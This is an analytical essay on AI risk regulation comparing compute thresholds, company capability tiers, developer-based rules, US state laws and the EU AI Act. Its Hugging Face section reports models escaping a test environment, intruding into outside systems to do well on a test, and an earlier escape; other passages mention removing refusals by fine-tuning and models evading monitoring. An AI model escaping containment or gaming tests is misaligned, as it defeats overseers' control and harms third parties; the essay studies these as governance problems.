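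The weakness of using compute is that it measures how much training took place, and a small amount can be enough to do damage. Somebody could download a model and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This would use negligible compute, but it may change the risk more than training on 5 trillion tokens of news articles would. The legislators recognised the problem in another recital, quoted by Khutsishvili, which lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still call such a person a provider, but it might not be able to find them. In practice, the original developer has to foresee such modifications before releasing the weights.

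### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stricter duties begin. It is closer than compute to what regulators care about, but applying it requires a finished or nearly finished model and someone competent to test it. Companies have written most of these thresholds so far.

The EU has built on this in its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter define their own "systemic risk tiers" for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached, so that the company always has a next boundary to watch for.

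OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out the tiers the company uses for this purpose. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help comparable to public sources, or technical help with known methods | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
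| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help for experts | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a person |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at about expert level on long tasks and can reliably evade monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

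The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but OpenAI has not worked out tiers for this risk. It calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing models beforehand. This is an exception to the case for sorting models, because the company that knows most about what its model can do would rather monitor how people use it.

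To place a model in one of these tiers, OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. A low score on some of these tests can rule that out, but a high score is not conclusive, so OpenAI then considers further evidence, including attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

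The 2026 tiers supplement an older internal policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, that closely resemble Tiers 2 and 3. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical one also needs them during development, even if nobody plans to release it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for not specifying its responses to Critical capabilities and for giving no details of the tests.

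Under this policy, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had not shown that Astra could break into hardened critical systems unaided.

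Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has run into the same difficulty with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, which it then called AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one.

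Anthropic has also had to clarify the wording of the threshold. The February 2026 version referred to AI that fits two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Readers could take this to mean doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities. In April the company clarified that it meant progress. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress, because they may still be limited by the number of chips. A revision in May changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

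Anthropic has also changed what a threshold triggers. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough from every threshold, or if it had passed one and the next standard of safeguards was in place. The 2026 rewrite introduced published safety goals and risk reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for the same purpose, with early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one.

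These policies have advantages over a compute threshold. They specify the harm, and they would still cover a model trained with little compute if it had a dangerous ability. But the company sets the capability threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it can revise all three. The Code should help, because it makes the tiers part of how a signatory shows compliance with a law that the Commission can enforce. According to CADE, the AI Office, the Commission department responsible, has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

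### Dangerous compared with what?

OpenAI and the EU measure capability against different baselines. In its weapons tier, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model to the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The EU compares a model with the most advanced models of the day. The Commission states in its guidelines that this level will change as capabilities increase.

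A model can therefore lose its high-impact capabilities, in the legal sense, without changing. If a model can teach a novice to make a nerve agent, the novice is no less dangerous after a competitor releases a more capable model. One argument for the moving baseline is that an attacker with access to the newer model gains little from the older one, and defences may have improved in the meantime. The Commission mentions society's adaptation to advanced models as a reason the tier's membership may change. But this argument depends on the newer model being equally easy to misuse. An older model that anyone can download may remain an attacker's best option long after more capable models are released.

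In October 2026, the best downloadable models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a laboratory restricts a model because of its cyber capabilities, similar capabilities will be available to download about half a year later, unless the developers of open models apply their own threshold.

### How a compute line ages

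When EU legislators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2024, it was close to the compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the EU threshold. The largest known data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. On the Commission's assumptions about those chips, the whole site could in principle reach the threshold in about eight hours.

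Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that Epoch thinks are below it but might be above. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The list includes Inflection-2, at about 1.0×10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, so models in the same tier can differ in compute by a factor of 46. The list does not count variants that developers built on the same base model.

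Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would limit the number of models above it for only a few years. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms. Epoch concluded that a regulator would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

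Meanwhile, developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. An ability that first appears at 10^25 FLOP will be available two years later at about 1.1×10^24, in models the presumption does not cover. Raising the threshold would leave more such models uncovered. The threshold should go up if the tier is meant to follow the most advanced models, but down if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

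Distillation further reduces the compute needed for the same ability. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "parent". Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the student's total, but the compute used to generate private training data does. For example, the parent could be the model with 400 billion parameters, which generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 70 billion parameters.

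- Generating the text takes about 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion operations, or 4.0×10^24.
- Training the student on it takes 6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion, or 2.1×10^24.
- The student's total is 6.1×10^24, below the line. With the parent's 3.6×10^25 included, it would be 4.2×10^25, well above.

The total also depends on how much generated text the developer discards. If the developer generates twice as much text and throws half away, the discarded half counts and the total rises to just over 10^25, even though the student learns from the same amount of text. The Commission's broad definition of a model may close part of the gap, because it treats a provider's later development of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. That would not obviously cover a different company with permission to use the parent's output.

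A count of training compute leaves out the extra computation a model does when it is used. Because "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 get some of their ability this way, Epoch declined to infer o1's training compute from its scores. Users can apply more computation to each question without changing the model's training compute, and Epoch estimates that computing capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because newer models are more efficient. At those rates, an attack that costs $90,000 in computing this year would cost between $100 and $10,000 next year. Falling costs are as much a problem for capability tests, because a laboratory that tests with this year's budget may miss abilities that users can afford to draw out next year.

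### A filter or a verdict?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. She therefore recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defended it as a first filter for selecting models that deserve a closer look. They argued that other evidence, especially capability tests, should then determine what safeguards each of those models needs.

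The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Hooker presents strong evidence against using compute to decide how dangerous a model is, but Heim and Koessler do not propose that. The evidence is weaker against using compute to decide which developers to question first, since the alternatives require a model that already exists. Hooker's objection that capable models fall below the threshold still applies to this use, and distillation and extra computation at the time of use have made the problem more serious since 2024.

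A filter can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and the second mistake is worse. A company whose harmless model is caught has already spent tens of millions on training, and it pays for some tests and paperwork. If a dangerous model is missed, perhaps nobody runs the tests. That is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the duties just above it light. The EU has roughly done the first, but its duties are heavier than a pure filter would need, because security and incident-reporting obligations apply to a model above the threshold before any test has found a problem. The right to rebut the presumption limits the harm this does.

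The compute threshold works as a filter only if somebody keeps it current. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items it could postpone. The criteria are arguably more urgent, because the Commission would rely on them to designate a capable model that used little compute. The EU's Joint Research Centre has done some of the groundwork in six reports on the regulation of general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* describes the reports as significant. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25.

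## The case for sorting developers

Thresholds for models go out of date because models change quickly. The list of companies that build the most advanced models changes much more slowly. In 2025 it included between five and ten companies in the United States, and most will probably still be on it next year. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, conclude that the law should sort companies rather than models.

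*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, includes sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on building broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the proposal excludes narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims. A covered company's duties would concern how it trains, tests, stores and uses all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose the duties, and admit that they might disagree about them. The options they list range from regular disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants.

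### Risks outside any one model

Some serious failures would not show up in any model's training compute or test scores. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to train a powerful model. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the agent could be dangerous if it can query the weaker model. A team of small models raises a similar problem, since each may be far below a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and was almost certainly below 10^26 operations.

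A rule for models also requires someone to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models, and demanding a full report after every small change would be absurd. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or runs. It would also report big decisions between those reports, whether or not it described them as releasing a new model.

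The proposal also weakens the incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer has a reason not to look for them if finding one would bring it under the law. Under the proposal, whether the law applies depends on the developer's spending, regardless of what its tests find. A company may still have a reason not to look, however, if it prefers to have nothing alarming to report.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less convincing about the burdens of sorting by use. They argue that House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before using a language model to draft a job description. That is a good objection to the Texas bill, but the European Commission's draft guidelines exempt roughly this kind of tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan's better point is that users can do little about a model that deceives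 them, so it makes no sense to put the duties on users.

### What has to stay the same

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring and one weak process can affect everything the company builds. Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as an institution because mismanagement can make a safe account dangerous overnight.

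Sorting developers instead of models means assuming that the organisation's risk is stable, rather than the model's. The proposal assumes that a company in the top tier this year will still belong there next year, which seems fairly safe. A stronger version would assume that a company's practices, staff and security also persist, so that a careful developer stays careful. The evidence for that is poor. The advocacy group ARI charges that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped some of their own safety promises in the past two years. Whether or not Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy were justified, they show how freely a company can revise such commitments.

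The comparison with banks requires only the weaker version of the case for sorting developers. Regulators keep watching banks because a bank's conduct can get worse. Similarly, a regulator can use the label "large developer" to decide where to send inspectors, but can infer very little from it about what they will find.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have adopted part of the idea. Their laws start with the model, defining a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. The laws then use revenue to pick out "large" frontier developers, which have heavier duties.

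| Law | Training compute | Revenue of a "large" developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with independent audits from 1 January 2028 |

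The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue and covers the preceding calendar year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a laboratory to avoid the test by dividing itself among several small subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected this problem and pointed out that banking and labour law already have tests for common control. They added that such tricks would be hard to hide in an industry with so few leading companies.

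New York adopted these thresholds late. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law identified large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment used revenue instead. Skadden still lists a $100 million minimum for computing costs in New York, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that this minimum comes from the original text and that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model.

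The laws are therefore a hybrid. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of design a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. Four invented developers show where the state laws and the proposal differ.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on frontier AI | Largest training run | Under the state laws | Under the $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
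| Established laboratory | $20 billion | $10 billion | 3×10^26 | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product yet | None | $2 billion | 2×10^26 | Frontier developer | Covered |
| Company that combines many smaller models | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | 8×10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up that distils other models | $20 million | $30 million | 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |

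The spending test covers two developers that the state laws regulate lightly or not at all. In this example, though, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would also cover a model from each of the first three developers, so the proposal improves less on a low compute threshold than on the state laws.

Lawfare later published a similar proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body.

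### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that two models, one of them unreleased, were looking for information that would help them do well on a test. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later reported that a research model meant only for internal use had "the broadest confirmed role".

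Sorting by use would not have helped here. The models were taking a test, which is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and there was no deployer to inspect. A rule for models could have applied only if it covered models not yet on sale. A rule for developers would have covered OpenAI before it trained either model.

The failure was also in a company practice, the way OpenAI contained models during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI models had already left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Two escapes in three months suggest that a company's weaknesses can persist even while its models change. But Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents, each affecting three outside organisations. The problem seems to be common among leading developers, which is a reason to supervise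 all of them and not to rely on any one company's reputation.

### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

The AI Act is written largely as a product law. Many of its duties depend on someone "placing on the market" or "putting into service" a model or system. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions.

On one reading, this puts the Hugging Face incident outside the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took this view in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his argument that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

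The European Commission reads the Act more broadly, but its statements are not entirely consistent. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had described the same position a year earlier, before the incident. An anonymous Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny notes that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

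The two statements are compatible if the Commission means that duties begin with training but that it will normally wait for an effect on the market before enforcing them. But enforcement would then begin after containment had failed. Under the official's position, the Commission could punish an escape, but companies would have less reason to fear an inspection beforehand.

Legal scholars have not settled whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover such models and tests them against the exemptions for research and testing. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it is used only internally. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to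 unreleased models.

The Commission may soon have to take a position on its powers. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions to the most advanced developers include whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns a company's testing practices, whatever the Commission decides about its powers. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents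 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would go further than the anonymous official did.

Regulators could also take an approach that depends less on the status of a particular model. By signing the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping those promises.

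California's law has less of a gap because it covers a developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing and storing a model, as well as deploying it. New York's law is narrower in one respect because it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. It is unclear whether that covers an unreleased model that a company tests only in California, even if the company sells other products in New York.

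### Small firms and open weights

The most serious objection is that a small company can release a dangerous model. The start-up in the table might distil a capable model for a few million dollars and stay well below any threshold for large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate developers behind the frontier.

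Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer this objection by arguing that new abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so supervising those companies would give everyone else some warning. For cyber capabilities, the recent gap between closed and downloadable models suggests about half a year of warning. Governments could use that time to strengthen the defenses of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, partly by using the newest models. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this to strict controls on who may possess a model, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation.

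State legislators have gone a little further. Illinois applies some duties, including incident reporting, to all frontier developers regardless of revenue, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Those duties cover a small company with a very large training run, but not the start-up in the table. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to commission a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and that officials can update. Such a definition could cover the start-up if someone tested its model.

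The case for sorting the model itself, rather than its developer, is stronger when the model's weights are open. While a company runs a model on its own computers, good security and monitoring can reduce the risk. Once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run a copy, and the company's precautions no longer protect people from what others do with it. Publishing is itself a company decision, and the Carnegie proposal would require large developers to disclose decisions that add substantially to the risk of severe harm. But disclosure does not retrieve a downloaded model, and the proposal would not cover a small developer's release.

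The loss of control also has benefits. According to TechCentral.ie, Hugging Face responded to the intrusion using a Chinese model running on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that every defender needs broad access to AI.

### Is revenue the right measure?

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with no product can spend billions of its investors' money on training without counting as a "large" developer, while a carmaker that trains one frontier model can count as large because of its car sales. Classification by revenue can also lag behind a company's growth. Under the Illinois test, a company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 does not become large until 2028.

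The best defence of using revenue to sort developers is that it identifies companies that can afford audits and compliance staff, while the state laws use compute to measure danger. Revenue is also easy to check. This defence justifies lighter duties for a poor start-up, but not for a rich laboratory without customers.

Spending on research is a better measure for that purpose. It reflects what the company is doing now, and the Carnegie version counts planned spending, so regulators would not have to wait for last year's accounts. It could still fail if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop. Caputo (2025) explains that the focus on large companies made sense while developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, because regulators could track the resources and roughly predict the results. Caputo argues that this period is ending. A test of total spending would still catch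 a large company that switches to newer techniques, but it would miss a small company that uses them to catch up.

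## The case against fixed tiers

Classifying AI by use, model or developer produces imperfect categories, and some critics conclude that the problem is using fixed categories at all. These critics include digital-rights campaigners and a scholar with funding from a technology trade association, who attack the AI Act's tiers for nearly opposite reasons.

### Judging each deployment

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Even if a developer trained a model to refuse every request for false statements, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. This may work better than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

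They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and tools that detect bot accounts. They also want regulators to measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a lot in sexual images made without consent. The judgement about software flaws is badly out of date, given what OpenAI announced about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026, but applying the same method today would presumably lead to a different conclusion.

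Narayanan and Kapoor listed non-consensual images as an exception to their rule, then changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person in a picture has consented. A developer can only make the model refuse all such images, including those made with consent, which many consider a worthwhile trade-off. The EU's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual images will probably also lead providers to block much more than the law forbids.

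The essay is mainly about misuse, and its authors think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They don't propose a licence for each deployment either. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, takes that step with a scheme called the AI Deployment Authorisation Score. An assessor would examine a bundle of six things:

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

In the bundle, M is the model, D the data used to train and run it, A the actions the system may take, H the role of the people supervising it, C the technical controls (including the off switch) and U the intended use. The assessor scores the bundle from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well the system follows its intended goals and professional norms), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. Each score has a margin of error. Each country sets thresholds for each field, and by default a high-risk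 system must reach all five. Where lives or critical infrastructure are at stake, the bottom of each margin of error must also reach the threshold.

Saparning defines the risk and externality scores as amounts of harm, so the pass rule, read literally, would favour the most dangerous systems. The scheme makes sense only if a high score always means a safer system. The invented scores below assume this and are for two banks that use the same model to decide on loans.

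| Score | Threshold | Staff check every refusal | Refusals go out automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 70 | 81 | 66 |
| Alignment | 70 | 82 | 82 |
| Externality | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| Control | 80 | 90 | 55 |
| Auditability | 75 | 84 | 84 |

The first bank gets a licence. The second fails on risk and control, which its good record-keeping cannot offset. The assessor could still approve it on condition that staff review refusals. The AI Act would put both banks' systems in the same tier.

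A licence under this scheme is a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. It refers to a fixed file of evidence, so nobody can quietly edit the test results later. An authority can revoke it after a serious incident or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcing by refusing to cover uncertified systems. The scheme is untested, and it still relies partly on tiers, because somebody has to decide that consumer credit needs a control score of 80 and warehouse scheduling perhaps 50.

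Cost is the obvious difficulty. If a laboratory rents a model to 10,000 businesses and each assessment takes 40 hours, the first round takes 400,000 hours, or about 235 people working for a year. A new version every quarter could mean reopening all 10,000 assessments each time. Saparning also predicts that whoever runs the certification system will enjoy "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents". It counts these as strategic advantages, but small deployers would be paying for them.

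An assessor who looks at one deployment at a time would also miss some harms. If 500 employers use a model that slightly underrates people with gaps in their CVs, each employer sees a few debatable rejections, while an applicant may be turned down everywhere. The externality score is supposed to cover effects on third parties, but the evidence is spread across 499 other companies. Similarly, someone planning an attack could put each question to a different service. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think abuse is much easier to recognise from an account's whole history than from a single request. They want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, a duty that judging deployments separately would not replace.

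### When companies aim for a lower tier

Paz argues that companies will design systems around the tiers, for example by splitting a product into modules, renaming it, or leaving the risky step to a customer. The harm would then continue where regulators are less likely to look. On this view, regulators should consider how the tiers will change what companies build, as well as how risky each system is.

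Sharp boundaries between tiers strengthen a vendor's incentive to avoid the high-risk category. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) warns that the EU's tiers are probably too sharp and may cause "cliff effects". Suppose the high-risk duties cost a vendor €200,000 and the tier below costs nothing. The vendor saves money by spending any amount under €200,000 to leave the category, whether or not the change makes anyone safer. If duties rose gradually with risk, a small change to the product would save only a small amount.

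Governments can also move the boundary to suit a company. According to *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), France and Germany successfully lobbied during the negotiations to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the compute threshold for general-purpose models.

Some changes made to reach a lower tier are what legislators hoped for, such as a vendor removing the ranking feature from its hiring software. A vendor evades the rules if it keeps the feature and changes only how its marketing describes the product.

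Legislators can address much of this with anti-avoidance rules based on what a product does rather than how a company packages it. The European Commission's draft approach to combined AI agents is one example, and California's affiliate rule applies the same principle to companies. Regular review also helps, because the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if companies start moving into it.

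These rules work better against relabelling a system than against moving the work to a different one. However "system" is defined, a recruiter who finds the compliant ranking tool too expensive could still paste the CVs into a personal chatbot account, where the employer keeps no records.

Paz argues that finer categories and better data would not be enough, because if risk arises from how companies, users and rules react to each other, nobody can measure it in the product. Paz would have regulators map who makes which decisions, simulate how companies might respond to a rule, and revise the rule as they learn. This is good advice for drafting a law, but a company still needs to know its duties before it launches a product, and the law needs some basis for assigning those duties. Paz also gives no documented cases of companies splitting or renaming systems, and so shows that avoidance is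 likely but not how common it is.

### Rights that do not depend on a score

Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* appeared in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The digital-rights group argued that nobody may weigh a person's rights against a company's interests, and that a company assessing its own product has a reason to find the risk low. It gave the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Such software is usually considered trivial, but it systematically misgenders trans people.

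Access Now wanted every developer and deployer, in every field, to show through a human rights impact assessment that its system does not violate rights. It also wanted outright bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance. It considered a high-risk label inadequate for these uses because the label implies that safeguards could make them acceptable.

The formula for expected harm gives this objection some support because it doesn't account for who is harmed. In the invented job-screening example, 100 wrong decisions out of 10,000 produce 5,000 units of harm. Suppose all 100 are wrongful rejections and 60 of them fall on the 500 disabled applicants. The error rate is then 12% for disabled applicants and about 0.4% for everyone else. The total harm and the tier stay the same, but the difference in error rates would matter a great deal to a court hearing a discrimination claim.

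Kaminski argues that risk regulation comes with "policy baggage". Regulators who think in terms of risk look at whole populations and often at an average person, so they can overlook people who differ from the average. They also tend to ask how to fix a technology rather than whether to use it. Kaminski's example is American prescription-monitoring software such as NarxCare. Critics mostly want to make it less biased, and few want to stop its use, although one legal scholar found no scientific indication that such programmes reduce overdose deaths.

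Numbers can also hide political choices. When American regulators judged from animal studies whether chemicals in food were safe for humans, they settled on a conversion factor of 100, which was more a policy decision than a scientific finding. AI developers make a similar choice, usually without public debate, when they decide how large a gap in error rates between men and women is acceptable.

The AI Act leaves in force the laws that already protect rights, which is the best answer to the rights objection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply to AI systems in every tier. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Access Now held up as a model, a person facing a fully automated decision with serious effects can generally demand human intervention and meaningful information about how the system reached it. The AI Act adds its own bans and a right to complain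 to a market surveillance authority. Some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

This answer is weaker for the rights the AI Act itself creates. Ebers calls them "rudimentary", and the right to an explanation of a decision applies only if the system is high-risk. If a vendor wrongly exempts a ranking tool, a rejected applicant may lose that right. The GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not help either if a recruiter made the final choice. The applicant could still sue for discrimination, but would first have to suspect it.

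The dispute continued after the negotiations ended. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (May 2024), Leufer and Hidvegi argued that moving away from the GDPR's approach undermined the Act's ability to protect human rights. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), Mei and Sag went further and disputed the common academic view that EU AI regulation is fundamentally driven by rights.

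### Are the EU's tiers based on risk?

Ebers agrees that risk scores are poorly suited to fundamental rights, because an act either violates a right or does not. But his main complaint is that the AI Act gives too little weight to risk. His arguments deserve an answer, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the research and most of the recommendations would lighten companies' duties.

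One objection is that the Act counts harms but not benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, so an opaque system that diagnoses more accurately than a transparent one could be acceptable. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows this. In the invented example of dosing advice, the model makes 10 errors a year, which cost 100,000 in total. If doctors working without it would make 15 equally serious errors, costing 150,000, the top-tier system would save 50,000 a year.

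That is a strong reason not to ban the system, but a weak reason to move it to a lower tier. The saving exists only if the model makes 10 errors rather than 20, and the top tier's duties are meant to establish whether it does. In *The case of the EU AI Act*, an opinion piece written while the Act was a draft, Gerlach also cites the risk of not using AI and the burden that conformity assessments place on small firms. These are better reasons to make the tests cheaper than to skip them.

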